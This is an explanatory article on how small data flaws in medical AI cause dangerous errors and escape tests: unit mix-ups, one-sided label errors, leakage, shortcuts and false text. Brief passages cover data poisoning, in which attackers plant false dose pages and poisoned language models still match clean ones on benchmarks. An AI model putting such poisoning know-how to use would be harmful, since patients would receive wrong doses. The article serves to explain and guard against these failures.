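# How small data flaws cause serious failures in medical AI

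## What is a small data flaw, and what makes a failure serious?

Medical AI systems learn from large numbers of past examples to estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or whether a scan shows a tumour. The examples are patient records, images and text, mostly produced for treatment or billing, and they contain mistakes. A data flaw is any difference between the data and the truth about the patients or the medicine, whether accidental or deliberate. Most data flaws do no harm, but a few cause dangerous errors in systems that have passed their tests.

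In a hypothetical case, one number entered in the wrong unit more than doubles a child's dose. A nurse weighs the child at 44 pounds, which is 20 kilograms, and types 44 into a field that the dosing software reads as kilograms. The correct dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the child should get 15 × 20 = 300 mg, but the software proposes 15 × 44 = 660 mg. The software does the calculation correctly, so testing it on properly entered weights would reveal no fault.

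The same error has happened to real patients. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) analysed 1,291 reports that Pennsylvania healthcare facilities filed between December 2008 and November 2015, and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them. In one, emergency staff recorded a patient with seizures at 55.7 kg when the true weight was 55.7 pounds, or 25.3 kg. The patient received 1,100 mg of the sedating drug phenobarbital instead of 505 mg, became hard to rouse and was put on a ventilator. The report narratives describe ordinary records, pharmacy systems and infusion pumps, not AI, but a model that takes patient weights from the same field would receive the same wrong number.

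### How developers train and test a medical model

A risk model built on patient records learns from a table called the training data. Each row is a patient or a hospital stay, and each column is a fact such as age or heart rate, except for one that holds the label, the answer the model should give ("sepsis" or "no sepsis"). In training, the program computes a risk for each row, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to shrink the gap. After many passes over the table, its risks fit the labels, including any that are wrong.

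Developers keep some patients out of the training data. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, trained models to predict death in intensive care on 45,756 patients, used 9,804 others to adjust the settings and held back 9,806 for the final test. Regulators want the same separation. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development guiding principles* recommends that test sets be independent of training sets and that both represent the patients the device is meant for. An international forum of device regulators adopted nearly the same principles in January 2025, according to RAPS's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025).

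A held-back test set usually comes from the same hospital and the same years as the training data, so it reflects the same local practices. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes two harder tests, one on data from a later period in the same health system and one on data from a different institution. Some hospitals add a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but the people treating those patients don't see its output. Once the model is in use, software collects the patient's current data, the model returns a risk, and a risk above a chosen level triggers an alert.

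Image readers learn in much the same way, but from pixels instead of columns. The label often comes from a radiologist's written report and sometimes from a biopsy. The output is a probability of disease or a marked region on the image. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that image readers made up 1,039 of the roughly 1,300 AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025.

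A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next fragment of a text and adjusting itself towards the fragment that actually follows. Training therefore treats a false sentence about a drug as a correct answer. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, and score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases. In use, its input is whatever someone types, plus any records or documents that the surrounding software attaches.

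### The kinds of data flaw

| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | A patient had sepsis, and the record carries the label "no sepsis". |
| Proxy label: an easily recorded quantity in place of the one that matters | Developers want to predict illness and use the cost of past care as the label. |
| Wrong unit or code | The weight field holds pounds, and the software reads kilograms. |
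| Shortcut: a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it | Most of the pneumonia X-rays come from one hospital, whose machine prints a mark in the corner. |
| Label leakage: information that exists only because clinicians already know or suspect the answer | A model meant to warn of death receives the billing code for palliative care. |
| Missing subgroup: too few examples of patients who share a feature | A set of skin cancer photographs contains almost no dark skin. |
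| False text | A web page gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a language model trains on it. |

Deliberately planting false or manipulated examples is called data poisoning. *Automating Electronic Health Record Data Quality Assessment* (Ozonze, Scott and Hopgood, 2023) lists work pressure, awkward software and copying and pasting old notes among the causes of accidental flaws, and quotes a clinical leader's view that "no one knows how bad data is in hospitals".

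Data flaws can be as ordinary as inconsistent units. Kidney researchers who pooled records for *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* found up to six different units for creatinine, a routine blood test. Missing or inconsistent units affect as much as 14% of laboratory records in some systems, according to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*. A stranger flaw appeared in the heart tracings that Ismukhamedova and colleagues used, where the machine recorded 29,999 whenever it failed to find a P wave, the small bump that precedes each heartbeat. This happened in about a quarter of the records. A program that read the column without correcting it would have treated 29,999 as a measurement, so the researchers blanked it out and kept a separate yes-or-no marker for the absent wave.

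Label leakage is harder to spot because the leaked facts are true. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnostic codes from the same stay, and the predictions were nearly perfect. Hospitals finalise those codes after discharge. The influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, so the models were largely given the outcome they were meant to predict. Of 92 published models that used versions of one public database to predict something within a single hospital stay, 37 used diagnostic codes from that stay. Timestamps can also be misleading. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found 1,211 intensive care stays with a discharge summary dated to the first six hours, but staff had filed 98.6% of those summaries later. Patients died in 34.9% of these stays,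 compared with 12.0% in the whole database, so the researchers excluded the summaries.

### Three points of entry

The child's weight can do its damage at the moment of use, in training or in testing, and the results differ.

If the weight is wrong at the moment of use, a sound rule gives a dose of 660 mg, as already described, and correcting the weight corrects the dose.

Now suppose that the clinicians correctly gave the child 300 mg, but the record wrongly lists the child's weight as 44 kg. A model that learns dosing entirely from such files will arrive at 300 ÷ 44, or about 6.8 mg per kilogram. For a correctly weighed 20 kg child, it will propose 136 mg, less than half of what the child needs. The slip that caused an overdose at the bedside causes an underdose when it is in the training data. Correcting the new patient's weight does not help, because the model has learned the wrong dose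 per kilogram. In practice, the bad files would be a minority among good ones, so the error would be smaller.

In test data, the flaw makes the grading wrong. If whoever prepared the test computed the reference dose from the wrong weight, a model that proposes 660 mg passes and a model that proposes the correct dose, 300 mg, fails.

Investigators of a real failure often cannot tell these apart, since a wrong output looks the same whichever way it arose. The Pennsylvania cases are clear because people entered wrong data at the moment of use. Kopanitsa's evidence is less direct. He followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained or altered them, yet they performed worse than they had in validation. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. This is only an association in four anonymised systems, but it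 fits what other developers have found. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that its developers carefully matched the model's live inputs to its training inputs and still found differences once the model went live. Where nobody has established how an error arose, the cause should be recorded as unknown.

### Three meanings of "small"

People call a flaw small when it affects a small share of all the data, a small number of examples, or a small share of the patients it concerns. A flaw can be small by one of these measures and very large by another.

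The data of Ramadan and colleagues cover 422,534 hospital stays, of which 8,417 ended in death. Suppose clerks had marked 842 of those deaths as survivals. The wrong labels would make up only 0.2% of the data but 10% of the deaths, which are the events the model is meant to predict. If all 842 were among 1,000 deaths from one cause, the training data would show more than four in five patients with that condition surviving.

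Adding ten million correct records of other patients would lower the share of false examples to 0.008%, but the count would still be 842. An attacker who plants false text has reason to think in counts, because they control how many pages they write but not how large the rest of the training data will be.

Real flaws cluster. In *Automated data cleaning of paediatric anthropometric data from longitudinal electronic health records* (Phan, Borca and colleagues, 2020), a specialist reviewed 89,258 weight measurements of children at an English hospital and judged 208 of them (0.23%) implausible. In the hospital's wider records, fewer than 1% of weights and heights fell outside the World Health Organization's limits for biological plausibility, but the figure passed 2% in 2013, while departments were switching to a new electronic growth chart. The share also depends on what counts as an error.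 *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a genetic study of childhood growth, excluded between 4.2% and 16% of measurements in each of its groups of children, using a program that looks for duplicates and values carried forward unchanged as well as pounds entered as kilograms.

### Sensitivity, alert thresholds and AUROC

Phan and colleagues wrote a rule to find the implausible weights automatically. Set against the specialist's judgement, it did as follows.

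| | Specialist: implausible | Specialist: plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flagged the weight | 189 | 2,110 | 2,299 |
| Rule let it pass | 19 | 86,940 | 86,959 |
| Total | 208 | 89,050 | 89,258 |

The rule caught 189 of 208, a sensitivity of 90.9%. A medical model's sensitivity is calculated the same way, as the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. The rule also raised 2,110 false flags, so only about one flag in twelve was right. A rule that flagged nothing would have agreed with the specialist on 99.8% of the weights, but its sensitivity would have been zero.

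The rule flags any weight that lies more than a set distance from the line of that child's own growth. This threshold is usually two standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of typical scatter). Phan and colleagues raised it to 2.9, which cut false flags sharply and kept sensitivity above 90%. Raising the alert threshold of a risk model likewise reduces false alarms, at the risk of missing more patients.

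AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model that Ramadan and colleagues trained on after-the-fact codes reached 0.976. Given one stay that ended in death and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the stay that ended in death nearly 98 times in 100. But no doctor could have used it, because its inputs did not yet exist during the stay.

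### Why some errors cost more than others

All these measures count every error equally, but some errors harm patients far more than others, as two of the Pennsylvania reports show. In one, staff estimated a woman's weight at 63 kg when she weighed 58 kg, so her dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, was about 9% too high. Blood tests on two consecutive days showed too strong an effect, and a member of staff found the cause. In the other, a nurse mistakenly changed a premature infant's weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute, but the pharmacy still sent potassium for a 6 kg child and found only later that day that the dose was based on the wrong weight. A double check before the infusion did not stop the dose, which was roughly ten times too large. The infant's heart slowed dangerously, and staff had to resuscitate the child.

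The body tolerates a range of doses, so a modest error often stays within that range or leaves time for someone to notice. A tenfold error can exceed the range, and an overdose that large of a drug like potassium acts within minutes. Even the 2.2-fold phenobarbital overdose raised the patient's blood level above 50 micrograms per millilitre, when the usual upper limit is 40. Children are at greater risk of medication errors than adults, partly because staff calculate so many of their doses individually. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* cites reports that children are up to three times as likely to experience one.

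A missed emergency is also dangerous because, unlike a false alarm, it doesn't bring a clinician who could discover the mistake. Under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the condition requires, has the same problem. A person having a heart attack who is told to "see your doctor this week" goes home, away from the people who might have caught the error, while the time for treatment runs out. A failure is serious, in this sense, when acting on the output could kill someone, cause them lasting injury, or leave them in need of rescue before anyone has a fair chance to correct the error.

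Most wrong data never causes harm. Of the 1,291 errors reported in Pennsylvania, 966 reached the patient, 396 called for monitoring or intervention to prevent harm, and 11 caused harm. These figures cover only reported errors, so they don't give a rate for hospitals at large. Attentive staff probably account for part of the gap between 966 and 11. A separate item in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that an error by a factor of 2.2 is large enough that a clinician who knows the patient will often notice it, but warns that vigilance alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

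## How can a flaw in a few records produce a large error?

Three hundred wrong labels among 100,000 records can be harmless, or they can stop a model from raising any alert for a whole group of patients. The effect depends mainly on which records are wrong. Random errors shift every predicted risk slightly towards one half. But if the errors all label sick patients as healthy, and those patients share features that distinguish them from others in the data, the model learns to underestimate the risk for that group.

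### Random and one-sided label errors

Take a group of patients whose true risk of a condition is p, and suppose that clerks flip each label with probability r, whoever the patient is. A sick patient keeps the right label with probability 1 − r, and a healthy patient wrongly becomes "sick" with probability r. The share of the group with the label "sick" is therefore

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p),

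and a flexible model with enough data learns this share as the risk. With r at 10%, it learns a true risk of 5% as 14%, 40% as 42%, and 90% as 82%. The patients stay in the same order, because the gap between any two of them shrinks to 1 − 2r of its former size (here 80%) and doesn't change sign while r is below one half. At exactly one half the labels are coin tosses, and beyond that the order reverses.

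Now suppose that staff record a share a of one subgroup's true cases as healthy and make no other mistakes. Only some of the subgroup's cases still carry the label "sick", and the model learns the risk as

p(1 − a).

Patients within the subgroup keep their order, but the whole subgroup drops relative to everyone else. Both formulas are special cases of a lemma that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) for labels whose error rate varies from patient to patient.

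### An invented example with 100,000 records

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model on 100,000 records, including 1,000 from a subgroup with a true risk of 40%. Of the 400 patients in the subgroup who have the condition, staff have recorded 300 as healthy. Only 0.3% of all labels are wrong, but they cover 75% of the subgroup's sick patients. Because only 100 of the subgroup's 1,000 records show the condition, the model learns a risk of 10%. The hospital's alert threshold is 20%, so when the next 1,000 such patients arrive, the model flags none of them, and about 400 sick people go without an alert.

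If the same 300 errors had fallen at random across all 100,000 records, the error rate r would be 0.3%. The model would then learn the subgroup's risk as 40.06%, and everyone in the subgroup would trigger an alert.

Real patients in a subgroup don't all have the same risk. If the model estimates each person's risk at a quarter of its true value, it still flags those whose true risk is above 80%, but a doctor would probably notice them anyway.

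The example also assumes that the model can recognise the subgroup from its inputs. Suppose it can't, because 9,000 other patients with the same true risk and correct labels look just like these 1,000. The model learns a single risk for all 10,000. Of their 4,000 true cases, 3,700 are labelled correctly, so the learned risk is 37% and everyone gets an alert.

### Where one-sided errors come from

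A missing entry in a medical record usually counts as "no", so the resulting errors are one-sided. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how developers often label untested patients as healthy, which gives more false "healthy" labels to groups that doctors test less. If two groups both have a true risk of 40%, and testing reaches 90% of the cases in one and 45% in the other, a model learns risks of 36% and 18%. With a threshold of 20%, it flags only the well-tested group.

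Records can look accurate overall and still miss a large share of cases. Thuraisingam, Chondros and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the suitability of general practice electronic health records*, compared the records of 201,462 Australian patients with osteoarthritis against the national registers of joint replacements and deaths. The records were right about knee replacement for 96.7% of patients, but they missed the operation for 4,621 of the 12,475 patients who had it, or 37%. False entries were much rarer, at 784. The records also missed 41% of deaths. The researchers had planned to build a model that predicts knee replacement, but concluded that these outcome data were unfit for it.

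If every patient's operation were equally likely to be missing from the record, all risks would shrink by about the same factor and the damage would be limited. The damage is worse when the factor differs between groups. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) studies a condition that doctors often fail to record. Its method allows the share of true cases that are recorded to differ between groups, so the recorded risk is p(1 − a) with a separate a for each group. The method assumes that every true case within a group is equally likely to be recorded, which is hard to check.

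### A test on mammograms

An experiment on real images comes close to the invented example. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) took 192,090 mammograms from machines by three manufacturers and trained a neural network to separate dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. Fujifilm machines produced 2.7% of the images. For 30% of the Fujifilm patients in the second-densest category, the researchers changed the label from "dense" to "not dense", which affected roughly 680 images, or 0.35% of the data.

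On correctly labelled test images, the network's sensitivity fell from 92.3% to 75.0% for Fujifilm images but barely changed for images from the largest manufacturer, Hologic (91.5% to 91.4%). False alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, as one would expect if the network had lowered its scores for Fujifilm images in general.

Stanley and colleagues also put the errors into a random third of all the images, which the network could not distinguish from the rest. This made an estimated 8,700 labels wrong, nearly thirteen times as many. Sensitivity stayed at about 91% in every third, as long as the researchers set the threshold with correct labels. They tested only one network, one task and one error rate, and they treated the original labels as correct.

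*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports a broader test of the same idea. Researchers took eleven pairings of an image collection with a patient characteristic, such as chest X-rays with sex, and in each one relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They also trained separate networks to guess the group from the image, with AUROCs ranging from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUROC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the loss in the mislabelled group grew as the group became easier to recognise. A more capable model may therefore lose more accuracy from such errors if it is better at telling groups apart.

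### Shortcuts that are easier to learn than the disease

A shortcut can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Suppose that 1,000 of a developer's 10,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, and that a mark from one hospital's machine appears in the corner of 900 of those 1,000 and 100 of the other 9,000. A program that predicted pneumonia only when the mark was present would be right for 9,800 of the 10,000 X-rays.

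The mark looks the same on every image, while pneumonia varies in place, size and density, so the model learns to predict the labels from the mark first. Once its predictions are close to the labels, further training does little to teach it what the disease looks like. At a hospital whose machine prints no mark, the model gives low risk estimates to people with pneumonia.

A neural network can learn a shortcut from only a few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used three standard collections of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects), each with at least 50,000 training images. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and trained networks on each collection. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it noticeably raised the probability the network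 gave to that class. With the strongest pattern, one to three marked training images were enough to raise this count significantly. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, and for the digits it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks.

So few examples can be enough because the pattern occurs with only one class. A network that links the two therefore makes no mistakes in training. The effect also appeared with natural backgrounds such as autumn scenery, where ten photographs significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials. These 2022 experiments show that a handful of examples can create a shortcut, but they used no medical images, so they don't show how often this happens in medical systems.

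### Unit and code errors that multiply

A wrong unit changes a value by a fixed factor, and if that factor is large, one wrong record can distort the average of many correct ones. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and the second number is about 88 times the first. Suppose 99 healthy patients each have a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, and one more has the same level recorded as 88 µmol/L, which the software reads as 88 mg/dL. The average of the 100 values is then 1.87 mg/dL, which would suggest kidney disease in a single patient.

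The error spreads further if the software uses that average to fill gaps. Every patient without a creatinine test then gets the value 1.87, so one bad record changes the inputs for all of them. A measurement can be missing for most patients. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (van Os, Kanning and colleagues, 2022) used Dutch general practice records to predict heart attacks and strokes, and fewer than a quarter of the patients had a blood pressure reading from the starting year.

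Doctors also multiply errors when they copy and paste notes. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records* (de Andrade, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of intensive care records and cites a figure of 82% for copying and pasting in junior doctors' progress notes. When doctors copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note, it becomes several entries that appear to confirm one another.

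A single error in the rules that turn medical codes into training data can mislabel many records. If one line of a conversion table assigns a stroke code to the wrong disease, every stroke with that code is labeled "no stroke". These errors all go in the same direction, and they may be concentrated in the one hospital that prefers that code.

### How choices in data preparation change a model

The way developers define the outcome can have a similar effect, even when they make no mistake. Van Os and colleagues measured this using the records of 89,491 patients aged 40 to 65. They trained versions of a model that predicts a first heart attack, stroke or similar event from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. They prepared the training data differently for each version, then tested every version on patients whose data they had prepared in the standard way. They repeated the procedure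 50 times. The c-statistic in the table is a version of AUROC for events that happen over time.

| Preparation of the training data | Patients with an event | C-statistic | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: a diagnosis code or a new prescription counts as an event | 7.5% | 0.67 | Accurate |
| Only diagnosis codes count | 3.4% | 0.66 | Too low |
| Only prescriptions count | 7.5% | 0.68 | Accurate |
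| Gaps filled with a population average | 7.5% | 0.66 | Accurate |
| Patients with gaps left out | 11.4% | 0.62 | Too high |

Counting only diagnosis codes removed more than half of the events. If the removed events were spread evenly, a risk of 20% under the standard definition would be estimated at about 9%. The c-statistic hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order. Leaving out patients with gaps had the opposite effect. Only about 12% of the patients remained, and they had more events, probably because doctors measure blood pressure and cholesterol in the people they worry about. Other choices, such as collecting data for two or three years instead of one before making a prediction, made no relevant difference.

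The standard definition can also misclassify patients, because it counted a new aspirin prescription as a sign of a heart attack or stroke, and Dutch doctors also prescribed aspirin for pain and stable angina. The study can therefore show how much a model's predicted risks depend on the definition, but not which definition is right.

Sepsis has several competing definitions, and a model's measured performance depends on which one is used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its performance varied substantially between three common definitions. It did best under Sepsis-3, the current international consensus. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found lower scores for models that used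 Sepsis-3 and higher scores for models that used diagnosis codes from hospital records. These results are compatible because the first study compared definitions for a single model, while the meta-analysis compared different models in different hospitals. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, report that even small variations within Sepsis-3 can markedly change a model's measured performance.

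### Small shifts that cross a threshold

A small error in a model's risk estimate can matter a lot when an alert depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 21% and that the alert threshold is 20%. If the training data miss the condition in a tenth of the similar patients who had it, the model learns a risk of 18.9% and flags none of the 1,000. The same flaw would lower the estimate for patients with a true risk of 60% to 54%, and they would still be flagged. The damage therefore depends on how many patients lie just above the threshold.

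Random errors also interfere with thresholds, even though they preserve the order of patients. Menon and colleagues proved that when a fraction r of labels is flipped, a threshold of t has to become t + r(1 − 2t) to flag the same patients as before. With 10% of labels flipped, the hospital would have to raise a threshold of 20% to 26%. If it doesn't, everyone with a true risk between 12.5% and 20% also triggers an alert, and staff get many false alarms. Only a threshold of exactly 50% needs no correction, and few medical alerts use one that high.

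Flawed labels do further harm if developers use them to choose the threshold. Stanley and colleagues set theirs so that 10% of the images labelled "not dense" would raise a false alarm. The flawed labels marked some images of dense tissue as "not dense". The network correctly gave many of these images high scores, which counted as false alarms, so the threshold had to rise to bring the rate back to 10%. With the errors in the Hologic images, which made up 89% of the data, the same network detected 89.8% of dense Hologic images at a threshold chosen with correct labels and 51.8% at one chosen with the flawed labels.

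### Rare facts in text

A language model's training data might include 20 web pages with the correct dose of a rarely used drug and 30 that give ten times that dose. The wrong number would then follow the words that introduce the dose in 60% of the examples. A model that learned these proportions and always chose the most likely continuation would give the wrong dose every time. If ten of the wrong pages had given the correct dose instead, the model would give the correct dose every time.

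Billions of pages on other subjects would not help, because they don't contain the words that lead up to this dose. For a common drug with 10,000 correct pages, the same 30 false ones would make up only 0.3% of the examples. A model therefore learns errors most easily about rare drugs and rare diseases, whether the errors come from one careless website that others copy or from someone who plants them.

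A model's answer depends on more than the number of pages that state it. Models also use related text, such as the doses of similar drugs, and developers remove many duplicates and unreliable pages before training. Both can help a model give the correct answer even when only a minority of pages state it, but an obscure drug has less related text.

### When flaws wash out

Label errors do little damage when they are unrelated to who the patient is, the right label is still the most common one among similar patients, and there are enough of those patients. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their network still read more than 90% of the test digits correctly. This worked because the right label was still slightly more common than any other. Of every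 101 labels on pictures of a seven, about 11 were "seven" and about 10 were each of the other digits.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, that certain networks still reach the best possible accuracy as the data grow if errors are equally likely to produce any wrong label. The error rate must be below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. This limit is 50% for two labels, such as "sick" and "healthy", and 90% for the ten digits.

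Both results depend on plenty of data, and Rolnick and colleagues needed considerably more as the share of wrong labels rose. A small subgroup doesn't have enough data for this. If 8 of 20 patients are sick, two random errors could both record sick patients as healthy, lowering the recorded risk from 40% to 30%.

A model can tolerate some label errors that are not completely random. Menon and colleagues proved that it can still learn to rank patients correctly by risk if the errors are most common in borderline cases, where the true risk is near one half, and meet some further conditions. Errors in much human labelling may follow this pattern, since experts disagree most about difficult images.

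Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compared 37,651 pregnancy records from a Dublin maternity hospital with a list that the hospital's diabetes team compiled from laboratory results. Of 3,952 women with confirmed gestational diabetes, 564 (14.3%) had no such diagnosis in their records, while another 771 women were recorded as having it by mistake. The total number of cases in the records was therefore only about 5% too high. A model trained on the raw labels and one trained on labels on which the two sources agreed each reached an AUROC of 0.817. Performance fell gradually as the researchers deliberately flipped more labels.

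Random errors in the inputs can be more harmful than random errors in the labels, especially if the input is rare. Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, trained models to predict dementia from the past diagnoses of 6,794 people and flipped between 5% and 30% of the entries. At 5%, the largest weight in one model fell from 0.98 to 0.37, the fourth largest fell from 0.83 to 0.05, and the fifth largest became the first. This may be because false entries outnumber true ones when a diagnosis is rare. If 68 of the 6,794 people have a certain diagnosis, flipping 5% of the entries removes it from about 3 of them and adds it to about 336 people who never had it, so only about one in six people recorded with the diagnosis has it. However, 5% is a high error rate for every column, and the simulation treats the original records as free of errors.

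Models can also do well on uncleaned hospital data. Lee-St. John, Kanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms*, used the records of 558,105 patients at a hospital in Abu Dhabi to predict a first stroke or heart attack within twelve months. They retrained the model for each of 66 successive months and tested it on that month's patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.830 to 0.909. Any errors in the records did not prevent the model from ranking patients well overall. But each monthly figure is an average over at least 16,000 patients, and a model could reach it while predicting poorly for a few hundred of them.

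## Why do accuracy tests and benchmarks miss the flaw?

Most test scores are averages over many patients or questions, so an error confined to a small group barely changes them. Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, also counts a missed emergency the same as a false alarm. In the hypothetical hospital with 100,000 records, the model that misses every sick patient in the subgroup would be slightly more accurate than a model trained on correct labels.

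### Scoring the 100,000-record example

Suppose the hospital tests both models on 100,000 new patients with the same mix as before, including 1,000 from the subgroup, of whom 400 are sick. The model trained on correct labels flags the whole subgroup, so it is right about the 400 sick patients and wrong about the 600 healthy ones. The model trained on flawed labels flags no one in the subgroup, so it is right about the 600 healthy patients but gives no alert for the 400 sick ones. If the two models agree on the other 99,000 patients, the flawed model classifies 200 more patients correctly, which makes its accuracy 0.2 percentage points higher.

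The hospital, however, alerts at a risk of 20%, which means it accepts four false alarms for each sick patient found. A missed case therefore counts as much as four false alarms. Flagging the whole subgroup produces 600 false alarms, while flagging nobody misses 400 cases, equivalent to 4 × 400 = 1,600 false alarms.

If the test labels come from the same records, they probably share the flaw. In that case, only 100 of the subgroup's patients count as sick in the test. A model that flags none of the subgroup is right for 900 of them, and a model that flags them all is right for 100, so the flawed model's accuracy advantage grows from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

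Sensitivity would show the flaw more clearly, but flawed test labels hide part of the difference. Suppose there are another 4,600 sick patients outside the subgroup, and both models flag 80% of them. With correct test labels, overall sensitivity is 73.6% for the flawed model and 81.6% for the other model. With flawed test labels, the figures are 78.3% and 80.4%, and a hospital could easily overlook so small a gap. AUROC also changes little. It is calculated from pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and only 8% of those pairs include a sick patient from the subgroup. If the share of those pairs in which the model ranks the sick patient higher drops from 90% to 70%, AUROC falls by only about 0.016.

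Sensitivity within the subgroup would fall from 100% to zero even with the flawed labels, but someone has to know which subgroup to check.

### Test data from the same source

A test set chosen at random from the same collection as the training data has the same flaws. The program that predicted pneumonia from the mark in the corner of the X-ray would score about 98% on the held-back images too, because the mark appears with pneumonia just as often in them. At a hospital whose machine prints no mark, the program would flag nobody, but its accuracy would still be 90% if 10% of the patients had pneumonia.

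Testing on a random sample of held-back hospital stays also misses label leakage, because those stays contain the same after-the-fact codes. Such a test can detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not a flaw that runs through the whole dataset.

### Models that tie on a test and differ elsewhere

Two models can reach the same score in different ways. One might recognise pneumonia from the lungs and the other from the mark on the image. If the two signs nearly always occur together in the test images, the test can't show which sign each model uses. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data don't contain enough information to choose between models that fit them equally well.

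In one example from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained several copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting values. They scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Based on the ordinary test, the developers could have released any of the copies.

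Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, searched six medical language models for the internal units that most affected their answers to MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. When they replaced the activity of these units with its average value in one model, accuracy fell by 28.4 points on MedQA but stayed about the same on two other medical benchmarks. A score on one benchmark may therefore depend on parts of the model that matter little for another. The researchers didn't examine data flaws, and they didn't run the same test on randomly chosen units for comparison.

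### Questions that nobody asks

A benchmark can detect a false belief only if one of its questions depends on that belief. The language model that learned ten times the correct dose of a rarely used drug loses no points on a 1,000-question benchmark if none of the questions concerns that drug, and only 0.1 points if one does. Nobody would notice a drop that small, because for a model that answers about 90% of questions correctly, the choice of questions alone shifts the score by about one point.

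Multiple-choice questions make the error even easier to miss. They list the correct dose among the options, so a model may choose it there but write the wrong one when a patient asks an open question. Differences like this between tests and real use help explain how language models that researchers have poisoned with false medical text can match clean models on standard benchmarks.

### Too few cases

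A model can pass every case in a test and still fail on later cases. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

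Ruling out an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. A test of 1,000 cases would miss such an error about nine times in ten.

Finding no errors in 30,000 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 10,000 only if the error could occur in every case and the cases are independent. If a flaw affects only a subgroup that makes up 1% of patients, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them, so the upper limit for that subgroup is 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take a random sample of three million patients. Asking about the same patient in 16 slightly different ways also provides much less information than asking about 16 patients.

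### What grading rubrics catch

A benchmark can use open questions instead of multiple choice, but someone then has to grade the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench contains about 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote a rubric for each one, listing criteria that earn or lose points, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

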